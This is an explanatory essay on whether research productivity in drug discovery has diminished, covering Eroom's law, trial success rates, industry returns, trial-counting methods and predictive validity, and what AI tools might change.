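# Does Automated Research Hit Diminishing Returns in Biology and Neuroscience?

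## What diminishing returns to research means and how it is measured

Research has diminishing returns when each added unit of effort yields less than the one before. A unit of effort might be a year of a scientist's work or a million dollars of spending, and the yield might be a new drug, a denser computer chip or an extra year of life. Economists care about this because people have grown richer and healthier over the long run mainly by finding better ways of doing things. If better ways get harder to find, a country has to keep adding researchers to improve at the same pace.

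Biology is a puzzling case because drug research became less productive even as its tools improved enormously. According to figures collected in *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016), DNA sequencing has become more than a billion times faster since the 1970s. New methods of making compounds in bulk let one chemist produce perhaps 800 times as many drug-like molecules in a year. High-throughput screening, in which robots test large libraries of compounds against a protein, cut the cost of such tests tenfold. Yet between 1950 and 2010, the number of new drugs approved in the United States per inflation-adjusted billion dollars of research spending fell roughly a hundredfold. Scannell named this decline "Eroom's law" in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, spelling the "Moore" in Moore's law of computer chips backwards.

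AI may be another impressive tool that biology adopts without increasing its research output, as happened with sequencing and screening, or it may increase output where they did not. Which is more likely depends a good deal on the kind of diminishing returns biology has experienced.

### The productivity identity

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, start from a piece of accounting:

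rate of progress = research productivity × research effort

Effort is the number of researchers. Where only spending figures exist, the economists divide spending by a skilled worker's wage to get the number of researchers the money could have hired. Research productivity is progress divided by effort.

Suppose that 100 researchers work on a disease and its death rate falls by 2% a year. Thirty years later, 800 researchers work on it and the death rate still falls by 2% a year. Patients would notice no slowdown, but each researcher now contributes an eighth as much as before, so productivity has halved three times, or about once a decade. If that trend continued, keeping the same pace for another thirty years would take 6,400 researchers.

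Research can therefore progress steadily even as its returns diminish steeply. Drug research looked much like this for decades. Scannell points out that regulators kept approving some 20 to 30 new drugs a year until around 2010, while spending per drug grew.

The identity is arithmetic and doesn't explain why productivity fell. The measured fall also depends on the unit of progress. For most fields, Bloom and colleagues measure progress in percentages, so a crop whose yield rises by the same number of bushels every year counts as slowing down. They concede that a more accurate title for their paper might have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" They use a gentler standard for medicine. Because life expectancy has risen linearly rather than exponentially, they ask only whether a constant number of researchers can produce a constant number of new drugs, or save a constant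 number of years of life, each year. The productivity of medical research fell by that standard too.

### Three forms of diminishing returns

The familiar picture is an orchard. Early pickers clear the low branches, and later ones need ladders for the same basket of fruit. In research this means that ideas get harder to find as a field advances, and Bloom and colleagues write it as

research productivity = α × A^(−β)

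where A is the level the field has already reached, α is a constant and β sets how fast returns shrink. If β is zero, productivity never falls. If β is one, it halves each time A doubles.

Research productivity can fall even if discoveries are not getting harder to find, because the way scientists work may have become less effective. *Scientific slowdown is not inevitable* (2022), an essay in the magazine Works in Progress, makes this argument, pointing among other things to the time scientists lose to grant applications. Scannell makes a related point about medicine, where doctors in the 1950s and 1960s tried out drugs on patients in ways that may have been very productive but would horrify people today. He also describes a problem specific to drugs. Old drugs become cheap generics and work as well as ever, so a new drug has to improve on an ever better and cheaper stock, which makes it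 harder to develop one worth having even if ideas for drugs may be no harder to find.

AI could help with some of the causes of diminishing returns. Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, describes research as a search in which most attempts find little of value. Each researcher can master only a small share of what is known, and that share shrinks as knowledge accumulates, which he calls the burden of knowledge. An AI system trained on nearly everything written is not limited in this way. In his talk *AI in Research & Development* (2026), Jones gives the example of a DeepMind system that proposed about ten times as many stable materials as chemists had known. Such a system helps when the easier discoveries have already been made, but even a large gain need not raise research productivity, the progress made per unit of effort. If cheap AI attracts much more effort to a field,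 the field may advance faster while each unit of effort yields less. Something similar happened in computer chips, where research effort rose eighteenfold while chip density kept doubling at a steady rate.

Crowding depends on how many people are working at the same time, so unlike the depletion of easy discoveries, it eases when people spread out. Four people looking for lost keys in a small flat will not find them four times as fast as one person, especially if they don't tell each other where they have already looked. Economists call this "stepping on toes", and patent races are a standard example. They account for it by replacing the number of researchers S with S^λ, where λ is less than one. If λ is three quarters, twice as many researchers produce about 1.7 times as much, and eight times as many produce less than five times as much.

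Bloom and colleagues leave crowding out of their main estimates, partly because research effort usually grows gradually and people have time to find separate problems. They grant that crowding could matter if research effort doubled within a single year. AI can add effort about that abruptly. Thousands of copies of one model, trained on the same papers, might well propose the same experiments, but a single system that tracked what every copy had tried could also reduce duplication below the level in human laboratories. It is not obvious which effect would be larger.

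Returns can also diminish when one input improves while another stays fixed, because the fixed input becomes a bottleneck that increasingly limits overall speed. If dough takes three hours to rise and one hour to bake, an oven that works twice as fast cuts the total from four hours to three and a half, and even an instant oven would leave three hours. This can happen without ideas running out or people getting in each other's way. Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors, calls such bottlenecks "weak links". In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he observes that people now have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive.

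AI's strengths may help least with research bottlenecks, because a better model improves the steps it performs but doesn't shorten the waiting in other steps. Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) models AI's effect on a field as depending on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are. Forecasts of how much AI will speed up science differ largely because they make different assumptions about those bottlenecks. Finding the bottlenecks in medicine requires following a drug from the first idea to the pharmacy.

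### From a biological idea to an approved drug

Work on a new drug usually begins with a target, which is a molecule in the body, most often a protein, that researchers believe drives a disease. They look for evidence in patients' genes, in cells and in animals that changing the target would change the disease. Chemists or biologists then search for a candidate molecule that acts on the target. They measure how tightly the candidate binds to the target, whether it also affects other proteins, and whether the body is likely to absorb it and keep it long enough for it to work.

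Researchers then run preclinical tests in cell cultures and animals. These studies are usually small, according to Biotility's *Drug development overview*, but they must provide detailed information on dosing and toxicity. Researchers also use them to try to predict whether the drug will help patients, which is much harder to learn from animals than dosing or toxicity. Before giving the drug to people, a developer in the United States sends the animal data, manufacturing details and trial plans to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whose reviewers have 30 days to respond.

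Human trials then run in three phases. The figures below come from the FDA's *Step 3*, a guide for patients, and are rough.

| Phase | What researchers measure | Participants | Length | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | Tolerable dose, immediate side effects, how the drug behaves in the body | 20 to 100 | Several months | About 70% |
| Phase 2 | Further safety data, early signs of benefit | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
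| Phase 3 | Whether the drug benefits patients, rarer and longer-term side effects | 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | About 25–30% |

A developer generally needs adequate data from two large controlled trials before asking the FDA for approval. Multiplying the three shares gives a 6 or 7% likelihood of approval for a drug that enters Phase 1, when it is first tested in people. *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies* (Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual industry benchmark as somewhat higher, about 10%.

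Scannell and Bosley describe the whole path as a chain of filters, with the cost per surviving candidate rising at each one. Researchers can quickly check a filter only against the next one. A laboratory screen, for example, looks successful if the candidates it selects do well in animals. If results in animals poorly predict results in patients, the screen can look successful for years while contributing nothing to the supply of useful drugs.

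### Why the choice of output matters

Because this path is long, someone measuring research productivity can stop at almost any point along it. Benjamin Jones makes the same observation about AI. The goal might be to determine a protein's shape or to help someone survive a cancer, and the second requires many tasks that the first does not. AI can transform productivity for a narrow goal like the first while barely changing it for a broad one like the second.

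Papers are the easiest research output to count, but probably the worst measure of productivity. Works in Progress argues that papers and citations stopped being a good measure of useful work once scientists' careers came to depend on them. Bloom and colleagues avoid this problem by counting medical papers as research effort and years of life saved as output. If AI doubled the number of papers and changed nothing else, productivity would appear to double when measured as papers per scientist, but to halve when measured as years of life saved per paper.

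Even within one careful study, the measured decline in research productivity can depend on what counts as research effort. Bloom and colleagues find that cancer research productivity fell by a factor of 1.2 between 1975 and 2006 if all papers count as effort, and by a factor of 4.8 if only clinical trial reports count.

Counts of drug candidates are more closely tied to medicine, but a company can raise them by lowering its standards. Approvals are harder to inflate and have long, public records, which is why so much of the literature relies on them. However, a marginal cancer drug and a COVID vaccine each count as one approval. Approvals can also rise while the benefit per drug shrinks. Approvals per dollar recovered a little after 2010, but Scannell notes that the number of eligible patients per new drug fell, partly because companies turned towards rare diseases.

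Most people want medical research to give them more healthy years of life. Scannell thinks nobody can measure precisely how many years new drugs add, because doctors take years or decades to learn how best to use a drug, and surgery, diagnosis and nursing meanwhile improve too. The number of drugs approved is a reasonable compromise for comparisons over long periods, but it doesn't measure health.

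### Speed, cost and success rate

Claims that AI "accelerates" drug discovery often conflate three quantities that can change independently. If a company puts 100 drugs into trials at an average of $100 million each and wins approval for ten of them ten years later, it has spent $1 billion per approved drug.

If AI halved the time and changed nothing else, the company would have the same ten drugs five years sooner, at nearly the same cost except for some savings from tying up capital for less time. Patients waiting for those drugs would benefit greatly, but research productivity would barely change. Halving the cost of each trial programme would cut the cost per approved drug to $500 million, and so would doubling the success rate, which would yield twenty drugs from the same 100 attempts. Improving one of these quantities can also worsen another, since a company that rushes weak candidates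 into trials gains speed but lowers its success rate.

The effect of a higher success rate also depends on which phase improves. Using the FDA's rough shares of drugs that pass each phase, the likelihood of approval would rise from about 6% to about 9% if no drug failed in Phase 1, or to about 19% if no drug failed in Phase 2 instead.

In the industry's recent figures, these quantities did not move together. *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026), from the IQVIA Institute, the research arm of a firm that runs clinical trials, reports that companies launched 79 new drugs worldwide in 2025, more than the year before. Yet the median length of clinical development reached ten years, according to IQVIA's *Accelerating drug development from first in human to approval* (2026). Success rates across the industry stayed flat. Among small companies, however, Roland (2026), in *Global R&D Trends 2026 Report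 Finds Credible Signal on AI-Enabled Programs*, reports that 75% of AI-enabled programmes succeeded in Phase 1, well above the rate for comparable programmes without AI. The AI-enabled programmes did no better than their peers in Phase 2.

Roland finds the Phase 2 result mildly encouraging, because drugs that AI had only rushed into trials should have failed more often at that stage. That seems right, though the group of programmes is small. But Phase 1 mainly tests safety and dosing, so AI's advantage so far is in making molecules that people can tolerate. Judging whether AI is any better at choosing molecules that work requires results from Phases 2 and 3, and too few of these programmes have completed Phase 3 to analyse.

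## Drug approvals and health gains per unit of research since 1950

The longest baseline for judging whether AI changes the productivity of drug research is the series behind Eroom's law, which Jack Scannell and three colleagues published in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* in 2012. They divided the number of new drugs the FDA approved each year by companies' inflation-adjusted spending on research and development. They counted only drugs with a new active ingredient, which excluded new doses and reformulations of old drugs. According to *Counting Clinical Trials* (Durvasula, Eyuboglu and Ritzwoller, 2025), the spending figures came from PhRMA, the American drug industry's trade association.

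### Sixty years of halving

The number of new drugs per billion dollars fell about 80-fold between 1950 and 2010, halving roughly every nine years. An 80-fold fall over 60 years means halving every nine and a half years, while halving every nine years would give a fall of about 100-fold. Scannell later rounded the fall up to a hundredfold, and the data are too rough to show which number is more accurate.

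If the number of new drugs per dollar of research halves every nine years, it falls by only 7 or 8% in any single year, which a company could easily blame on bad luck. But at that rate, if a new drug cost $25 million in research in 1950, one would cost $50 million in 1959, $100 million in 1968 and about $2.5 billion in 2010, in constant dollars.

Scannell's team found that the fall was similarly steep in different ten-year periods, and that allowing for a delay of several years between research spending and drug approval made little difference.

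However, the underlying data are poor. Scannell compares such long series to "a Frankenstein's monster", because researchers piece them together from sources that changed over time. An approval in 1955 required far less evidence of benefit than one in 2005, yet each counts as one drug. Durvasula and colleagues call the usual measures of the industry's productivity "somewhat crude". But the errors would have to be very large to account for the whole decline. Even if the spending records overstate the growth in research fourfold, productivity fell at least 20-fold.

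### Four proposed causes

The decline was both very large and gradual, which counts against explanations based on single events. Scannell's team proposed four causes. He told Lubroth in *A Conversation with Jack Scannell* that he still thinks they are broadly right for the years up to 2010, with some amendments.

The "better than the Beatles" problem is named after a thought experiment in which every new song has to be better than the Beatles' songs, which are free and never grow stale. New drugs face similar competition from old ones whose patents have expired. In 1994, about a third of American prescriptions were for generics, which often cost a tenth as much as the branded version. Now more than 90% are. Companies had launched nearly all of today's antibiotics by 1970 and nearly all antidepressants by the early 1990s, and they have since moved towards diseases that old drugs treat badly,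 such as advanced Alzheimer's disease and some cancers that have spread. The stock of generics keeps growing, so this explanation is consistent with a decline that lasted sixty years. However, it only accounts for companies' move to harder diseases, and doesn't explain why those diseases have remained hard to treat.

The "cautious regulator" problem is that society tolerates less and less risk from new drugs. After thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, Congress passed the Kefauver–Harris Amendment of 1962, which required companies to prove that their drugs worked. Later scandals led to tighter rules, which regulators rarely loosened. Scannell would now rename this cause, since regulators mostly reflect what the public wants. The decline was also under way before 1962, so regulation cannot explain all of it. The pandemic offers some evidence that caution and procedure slow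 drug development. Deloitte's *Sixteen Years of Watching the Needle Move*, a look back at the consultancy's yearly study of drug research, reports that average development times fell when regulators were flexible and companies agreed trial plans with them in advance. Governments and companies were also spending unusually large sums at the time, so it is hard to tell how much the flexibility contributed.

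Companies also often responded to problems by adding people and money, which Scannell's team called the "throw money at it" tendency. They could afford to because the industry's profits were about twice its research spending in the early 1960s, and returns stayed unusually high until around 2000. Since the number of approvals barely changed, each budget increase lowered the number of drugs per dollar.

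Cancer research may be a more recent example of the same habit. About 1,500 cancer compounds were in human trials in 2018, and Scannell suspects that high American prices have drawn too many companies to the same few targets, though he has seen no proper analysis. Across the industry, however, the habit seems to have weakened. Total research spending rose from $284 billion in 2023 to $289 billion in 2024, according to the data firm Citeline, which was less than inflation.

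Success rates in human trials stayed flat for about fifty years, while knowledge of molecular biology and the capacity to test compounds improved enormously. This is evidence against the belief that knowing more molecular biology and testing more compounds will greatly raise the odds that a drug works in people, which is called the "basic research–brute force" bias. Around 90% of projects fail in people, and presumably nearly all of those looked promising in cells and mice. Scannell now mostly blames how poorly these laboratory models predict results in patients.

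No one has worked out how much of the decline each cause explains, and it may not be possible, because the causes affect one another. Good generics push companies into diseases with poor laboratory models, where testing more compounds helps least. Companies that expect a demanding regulator run larger trials, which need larger budgets. AI could directly change how companies choose and test compounds, but it can do much less about the generics that a new drug has to beat.

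### What happened after 2010

Writers in 2026 still disagree about whether the decline ever stopped. In *Robot chores*, an article in the trade magazine PharmaTimes, McCartney (2026) writes that productivity "has continued to decline" but gives no figures. The Century of Biology's *AI Versus Eroom's Law*, an essay by a biotechnology investor, says Eroom's law has "steadily continued" and cites Scannell for this. But Scannell told Lubroth that the number of drugs per billion dollars has "bumped around flat" since 2010.

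Scannell is right on the original definition. He reports that Ringel and colleagues found, in *Breaking Eroom's Law* (2020), that the downward trend ended around 2010 and a modest rise followed. Pande, Richardson and Conde (2020) describe the same paper as showing that costs had stabilised, in an episode of *Journal Club*, a podcast from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.

Bloom and colleagues find a similar turn in drug research productivity, which fell about elevenfold between 1970 and 2007, then partly recovered, leaving it about fivefold lower in 2014 than in 1970. *Talking About Eroom's Law*, a post on the personal blog tlint101, extends the calculation to 2024 and finds about 0.4 approvals per billion dollars in 2012–2015, followed by a small rise. None of these calculations shows the old decline continuing, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because they draw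 on much the same approval records and often on the same trade association's spending figures.

The line is flat because approvals and spending both grew. The FDA approved 57 new drugs in 2024, compared with an average of 53 a year since 2014 and a record of 71 in 2023, according to Healthcare Economist's *57 new drugs were approved in 2024* (2025). These totals include vaccines and gene therapies, which a separate FDA centre reviews, so they are higher than some other counts. Scannell estimates that approvals have roughly doubled since 2010. If Eroom's law had continued, productivity in 2024 would have been about a third of its 2010 level, so even with twice the spending, an agency that approved 25 drugs in 2010 would have approved about 17 in 2024.

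The case that productivity is still falling is stronger with a later starting date and more companies included. Citeline's total for R&D spending across the whole industry grew by 7.7% a year between 2016 and 2024, rising 1.8-fold, or about 1.4-fold after consumer price inflation. If approvals stayed near their average over those years, the number per real dollar fell by a little more than a quarter. At that rate it would halve about every 17 years, roughly half the speed of Eroom's law.

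Large companies' spending also rose, from $87 billion in 2014 to $163 billion in 2023, according to IQVIA Institute's *A Decade of Drug Development* (2024), although Citeline warns that one-off items such as Merck's accounting for its purchase of the biotechnology company Prometheus inflated the 2023 figures. These totals should not be treated as a continuation of the older series. For example, dividing 57 approvals by Citeline's $289 billion gives about 0.2 per billion dollars, half the blog's figure for 2012–2015, but the two spending totals cover different sets of companies.

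The break in 2010 probably reflects a real change. Pammolli and colleagues (2020), in *The endless frontier?*, studied more than 50,000 drug projects from 1990 to 2017 and found that failure rates had recently fallen at every stage of human trials. Companies had also become quicker to abandon drugs that were going to fail. Scannell attributes much of the recovery to genetics, which made it easier to match a disease mechanism with the patients who have it. In rare diseases with a simple genetic cause, researchers can often build laboratory models that predict patients' results fairly well. Genetics has helped much less with common diseases that involve many genes.

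The steep decline ended, and productivity has since stayed flat or fallen slowly, depending on whose spending one counts. None of the series shows a sustained recovery to anywhere near 1970s levels, let alone those of the 1950s.

### Industry returns and the effect of obesity drugs

Investors care about profit per dollar of research. This stayed high for decades, even as the number of drugs per dollar fell, because higher prices and larger markets let companies earn more from each drug. Returns began to fall around 2000 as research costs outgrew profits, and the industry now spends more on research than it earns in net income.

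Deloitte has estimated the expected return on large drug companies' research every year since 2010. It compares what the companies have spent on drugs in their late-stage pipelines with the profits forecast from those drugs, and expresses the result as an internal rate of return. A 7% return means that the forecast profits are worth as much as the research money would have earned in a savings account paying 7% a year. The yearly figures below come from the retrospective and from Deloitte's *Be brave, be bold* (2025).

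| Year | Expected return | Main influence |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 10.1% | Drugs with very large sales |
| 2014 | 7.2% | A cluster of valuable late-stage drugs |
| 2019 | 1.5% | Rising costs and smaller sales forecasts |
| 2021 | 6.8% | COVID vaccines and treatments |
| 2022 | 1.2% | COVID products left the late-stage pipeline on approval |
| 2023 | 4.3% | Start of a recovery |
| 2024 | 5.9% | Continued recovery |
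| 2025 | 7.0% | Drugs for obesity, diabetes and Alzheimer's disease |
| 2025, without GLP-1 drugs | 2.9% | |

GLP-1 drugs imitate a gut hormone that reduces appetite and helps control blood sugar. They account for more than half of the 2025 return, and two companies expect average peak sales above $2 billion for their late-stage drugs. Without GLP-1 drugs, the industry's return would be far closer to its 2019 low than to its 2010 level. Scannell told Lubroth that recent returns were probably below the cost of capital, meaning investors could have done better elsewhere at similar risk, and that GLP-1 drugs were distorting the whole industry's economics.

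The recovery still counts even though it depends on one class of drugs. Drug research has always made much of its money from a few big successes, and a treatment that millions of people want is a good result. The Century of Biology notes that small biotechnology companies and their investors had largely overlooked obesity because big companies showed little interest in buying such drugs. Obesity also had no cheap, highly effective generic for a new drug to beat, which fits the Beatles explanation rather well. However, one large success doesn't show that companies have become better at finding others.

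Deloitte's cost figures also suggest that the old decline has slowed but not reversed. The average cost of developing a late-stage drug, from discovery to launch, rose from $1.19 billion in 2010 to $2.23 billion in 2024 and $2.67 billion in 2025. Deloitte attributes most of the rise to more complex trials and harder patient recruitment, although US consumer prices also rose by nearly half over the period. After inflation, the cost rose by about 50% in fifteen years, while under Eroom's law it would have more than tripled.

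### Years of life saved

To work out the years of life saved from cancer and heart disease, Bloom and colleagues multiply three numbers:

years of life saved = share of deaths the disease causes × remaining life expectancy × percentage fall in the disease's death rate

Suppose a disease causes 25% of deaths among people who can expect to live another 20 years, and its death rate falls by 2% in a year. The gain is 0.25 × 20 × 0.02 = 0.1 years of life per person, or 100 years per 1,000 people.

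The formula includes the first term because people who survive one disease eventually die of another. If people face a constant yearly risk δ₁ of dying from the disease and δ₂ of dying from anything else, their remaining life expectancy is 1/(δ₁ + δ₂). When δ₁ is a small part of the total, even a large fall in it lengthens life only a little. The formula above comes from calculating how much this life expectancy rises when δ₁ falls slightly.

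Between 1975 and 2006, the number of papers on cancer rose about 3.5-fold and the number reporting cancer trials rose about 14-fold, while the years of life saved each year rose about threefold. Cancer research productivity therefore fell slightly per paper but nearly fivefold per trial.

The decline looks steeper from the mid-1980s. In 1985, each published cancer trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people, but by 2006 the figure was just over one year. For breast cancer, it fell from about 16 years to less than one. Bloom and colleagues also track heart disease research from 1968 to 2011, and find that its productivity halved about every ten years when measured per trial and about every twenty years when measured per paper.

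But cancer research had become more productive between 1975 and the mid-1980s. Bloom and colleagues suggest that ideas in some fields may get easier to find before they get harder. A new tool or theory can open up a field, and researchers may need some years to learn how to use it before they exhaust the easy opportunities, a pattern the orchard analogy doesn't describe well. If AI is such a tool, a rise in productivity over its first decade would be good news but would not settle whether returns diminish later.

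The measure also counts gains that didn't come from research. Fewer people smoke, which prevents deaths from both diseases. For cancer, Bloom and colleagues derive death rates from survival in the five years after diagnosis, and earlier diagnosis can lengthen measured survival even if nobody lives longer. These problems make the absolute number of years saved per trial unreliable. They could explain the downward trend only if the gains that didn't come from research were larger at the start of the period than at the end.

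### Counting the trials again

Durvasula and colleagues challenge the other half of the calculation, the number of trials. Bloom and colleagues counted trials using the labels that the US National Library of Medicine attaches to papers in its PubMed database. These labels are unreliable. The number of papers with the plain "clinical trial" label dropped from 19,937 in 2005 to 7,518 in 2006, apparently because librarians switched to more specific labels. Many papers that carry such labels are reviews or other articles about trials.

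To get a better count of drug trials, Durvasula and colleagues gathered 1.8 million papers published since 2010 that might report one. They read about 3,000 of the abstracts themselves and found that only one in nine reported a new test of a drug in people. They then had GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, classify 64,000 abstracts, and used its answers to train smaller models to classify the rest. This produced a census of 152,027 trial papers from 2010 to 2022. About 18% of them were probably included by mistake, a much lower share than with earlier methods.

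The number of trials in this census stayed close to its 2010 level of 10,903 each year. The share with American public funding was also stable, as was the share later cited by leading medical journals. Over the same years, the number of papers that cite trials without reporting one nearly doubled. Reviews of existing research account for part of the increase, and the number of such papers from China more than tripled. A search for clinical trials that didn't exclude these papers would return more of them every year, making research effort appear to grow.

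This is a serious problem for anyone who uses paper counts to argue that medical research has become less productive since 2010. It matters less for Bloom and colleagues' cancer results, because their data end in 2006 and the census begins in 2010. Durvasula and colleagues chose 2010 as the starting year because journals had by then adopted a standard format for reporting trials, which makes trials easier to recognise. Their census shows that the old labels are unreliable, but it does not measure how many trials there were in 1985.

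Mislabelled trials could well explain part of the measured decline in cancer research productivity per trial from 1975 to 2006. For them to explain all of it, the number of true trials would have to have risen only threefold while the labelled number rose fourteenfold. The labels would then have exaggerated the growth almost fivefold, which seems a lot. The small decline per paper could much more easily be an error. If a growing share of cancer papers merely summarised other papers, the effort devoted to new cancer research may have grown slowly enough to erase that decline.

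Durvasula and colleagues go further and argue that there is little evidence for a persistent decline in the industry's productivity. Their argument also depends on trials not having become more expensive. They cite a 2024 analysis by Sertkaya and colleagues, which used FDA records and contracts with the hospitals and clinics that run trials, and found that development costs were roughly constant between 2000 and 2018. If so, the last decade of the decline that Scannell described, from 2000 to 2010, may have been milder than it appeared.

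This is hard to reconcile with company accounts. If the number of trials and their cost both stayed flat, total spending on trials should have been flat too, yet large companies' research spending nearly doubled between 2014 and 2023. Some of the extra money may have gone into laboratory work, factories or buying other companies' drugs. The census also includes academic trials and new tests of old drugs, so a stable total could hide a rise in companies' trials of new drugs. Companies may also run trials they never publish. Durvasula and colleagues reply that this would distort the trend only if the unpublished share had changed, and they point to a study of about 600 psychiatric drug trials in which that share seems to have been stable since the early 2000s. The study is some evidence for their view, but psychiatry is a small part of drug research.

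The census barely affects the evidence for the long decline from 1950 to 2000, because Scannell's series did not use trial counts. Durvasula and colleagues call the evidence for a decline "quite thin", and they have good reasons to distrust industry spending data, but they offer no alternative figures for those decades. They conclude that the data cannot rule out stable productivity after 2010. Scannell thinks productivity has been flat since then, so the two sides disagree less about the recent trend than their papers suggest.

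### Better drugs and delayed benefits

A count of approvals doesn't measure how much each drug improves health, but it seems implausible that better drugs offset the whole decline in approvals per research dollar. To do so, the average drug approved in 2010 would have to improve health 80 to 100 times as much as one from 1950. The early drugs included antibiotics that saved people from fatal infections, and Scannell judges that most new drugs offer only small gains.

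The objection has more force after 2010, when a modest improvement in quality could turn a flat trend into a rising one. Pammolli and colleagues found that successful projects increasingly relied on new ways of acting on a disease, and that these projects were aimed at fewer patients. Fewer patients need not mean less benefit. A gene therapy that gives 2,000 children 40 extra healthy years each produces about as much health as a pill that gives ten million people three extra days. Each counts as one approval, so counting approvals doesn't show which kind of drug companies are making more of.

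Todd Wills of the American Chemical Society proposes judging the quality of new drugs partly by the novelty of their molecular shape, according to the trade magazine Drug Discovery and Development. This captures chemical invention, but a molecule can have an original shape and do little for patients. Revenue is another possible measure. Deloitte finds that drugs with novel mechanisms make up 28% of the late-stage pipeline but 53% of its forecast revenue, so buyers evidently value them. But revenue also depends on patents and insurance, and American cancer drug prices show that it can be a poor guide to years of life gained. Until someone measures the health that each year's new drugs produce, it will be hard to say whether research productivity has been flat or rising since 2010.

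Another difficulty is that dividing this year's drug approvals by this year's research spending compares the results of old research with the cost of new research. Money spent this year may lead to an approval in ten or fifteen years, and the drug may save most of its lives later still, once it has become cheap.

Comparing approvals with spending in the same year makes productivity look too low, but it doesn't change the trend if spending grows at a steady rate. Suppose spending rises by 7% a year and approvals follow ten years later. Spending doubles over those ten years, so the correct number of drugs per dollar is about twice the measured number. This is true in every year, so the halving time stays the same. The same holds for years of life saved per trial, as long as the number of trials grows steadily and the delay doesn't change. A lag therefore cannot explain sixty years of decline.

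The lag between research and approval matters much more around turning points. When spending growth slows, as Citeline reports it recently has, drugs from the earlier, larger increases keep arriving and productivity looks better for a while. When research improves, approvals don't reflect it for years. Most drugs the FDA approved in 2024 began as projects in the early 2010s or before, when companies had none of today's AI models, so the flat trend since 2010 is almost no evidence of what those models can do.

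## Why cheaper sequencing and faster screening did not yield more drugs

Between the 1980s and the 2010s, drug companies automated much of their early research. They became able to make and test far more molecules and to read genes far more cheaply, and many people expected more drugs to follow. But approvals per dollar kept falling until about 2010, and drugs that entered human trials did not become more likely to succeed. Most of the results are now known, so this period is the closest thing to a completed test of whether faster laboratory work produces more medicines. The test had no control group, so nobody knows how many drugs companies would have found without the new tools.

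### How the new tools worked

Chemists used to make new molecules one at a time. In combinatorial chemistry, they join sets of building blocks in every possible combination. With 100 blocks for each of three positions, they can make a million molecules from 300 blocks. This could raise the number of molecules one chemist makes in a year by perhaps 800 times.

In high-throughput screening of such collections, robots put a different compound into each of the hundreds of wells on a plastic plate, together with the target protein. A detector then measures a signal, often a change in light, that shows whether the compound has acted on the protein. The compounds with the strongest signals are called hits, and chemists modify them to make them more potent and easier for the body to absorb.

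DNA sequencing helps researchers find drug targets. Early methods read a few hundred of DNA's chemical letters at a time, while modern machines read millions of fragments in parallel and software pieces them together. Researchers can compare the DNA of people with and without a disease, or look for genes that a bacterium needs and humans lack.

Together these tools changed how companies looked for drugs, as Scannell described to Lubroth. In the 1960s, the pharmacologist James Black developed beta blockers by testing compounds on living tissue, probably pieces of beating guinea pig heart. When his team later looked for drugs against stomach acid, they tested some compounds in live animals, where one experiment could show whether a compound reduced acid, how long it stayed in the body and what side effects it had. Each round was slow and covered few compounds. By the 1990s, companies usually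 began with a single protein, screened for the compounds that bound it most tightly, and left tests in more realistic biology for later. In the early years of this approach, many of the tightest binders had other faults that chemists discovered too late to fix.

### Drug discovery as a series of decisions

Scannell and Bosley treat drug research as a series of decisions about which candidates to keep, each based on imperfect evidence. In their account, testing more compounds does not necessarily produce more drugs.

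Suppose a collection contains A candidates that would win approval if a company fully developed them, and U that would not. Each stage of testing lets through some share of the good candidates, called the true positive rate (TPR), and some share of the bad ones, called the false positive rate (FPR). After three stages,

good ÷ bad = (A ÷ U) × (TPR₁ ÷ FPR₁) × (TPR₂ ÷ FPR₂) × (TPR₃ ÷ FPR₃)

If 1,000 out of a million drug candidates are good, and each of three screening stages passes half of the good ones and 5% of the bad ones, then 125 good candidates and about 125 bad ones survive. If each stage passes 10% of the bad ones instead, 125 good candidates and about 1,000 bad ones survive. The share of good candidates among the survivors falls from a half to a ninth, even though each stage is only slightly less accurate, rejecting 90% of bad candidates instead of 95%.

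How well a stage separates good candidates from bad depends on its predictive validity, the correlation between candidates' scores in the test and their value in patients. A test with a correlation of one ranks candidates exactly as patients' results would, while at zero its scores are no better than chance. A reliable test can still have low predictive validity. For example, a mouse experiment can produce the same result every time even though that result doesn't hold in people, and repeating it with more mice won't correct the error.

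Testing more compounds helps because it lets a company be more selective. For example, it can keep only the best one in every thousand. But if the test scores barely predict how well compounds work in patients, being more selective mostly finds compounds that score well without being much more likely to work.

### What a small gain in predictive validity is worth

A simplified example, which is the author's own calculation, shows how quality compares with quantity. Assume that test scores and clinical value both follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, with a correlation of r between them, and measure both in standard deviations above the average. A candidate that scores s then has an expected clinical value of r × s. If a company tests N candidates and keeps the one with the highest score,

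expected clinical value = r × E(max of N)

where E(max of N) is the highest score one would expect among N candidates.

| Candidates tested | Expected top score | Clinical value if r = 0.4 | Clinical value if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.54 | 1.93 |
| 100,000 | 4.38 | 1.75 | 2.19 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 1.95 | 2.43 |

Raising a screen's predictive validity (the correlation between its scores and the outcome they predict) from 0.4 to 0.5 improves the result almost as much as increasing the number of candidates from 10,000 to a million. This is because the result is the top score multiplied by the correlation, but the top score rises by only about half a standard deviation for each tenfold increase in candidates, and by less each time.

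How much extra testing it takes to match a better test depends on what one measures. *Predictive validity in drug discovery* (Scannell, Bosley and colleagues, 2022) calculates the chance that the chosen candidate would work in patients if one in 1,000 candidates would. With 10,000 candidates, raising the correlation from 0.4 to 0.5 doubles that chance from 5% to 10%. To get the same improvement by testing more, a company would need about 40 times as many candidates. The advantage of a better test is smaller when the existing test is already good. In the simplified example above, raising the correlation from 0.8 to 0.9 helps only about as much as testing eight times as many candidates. The advantage is also smaller in late human trials, where good candidates are no longer rare.

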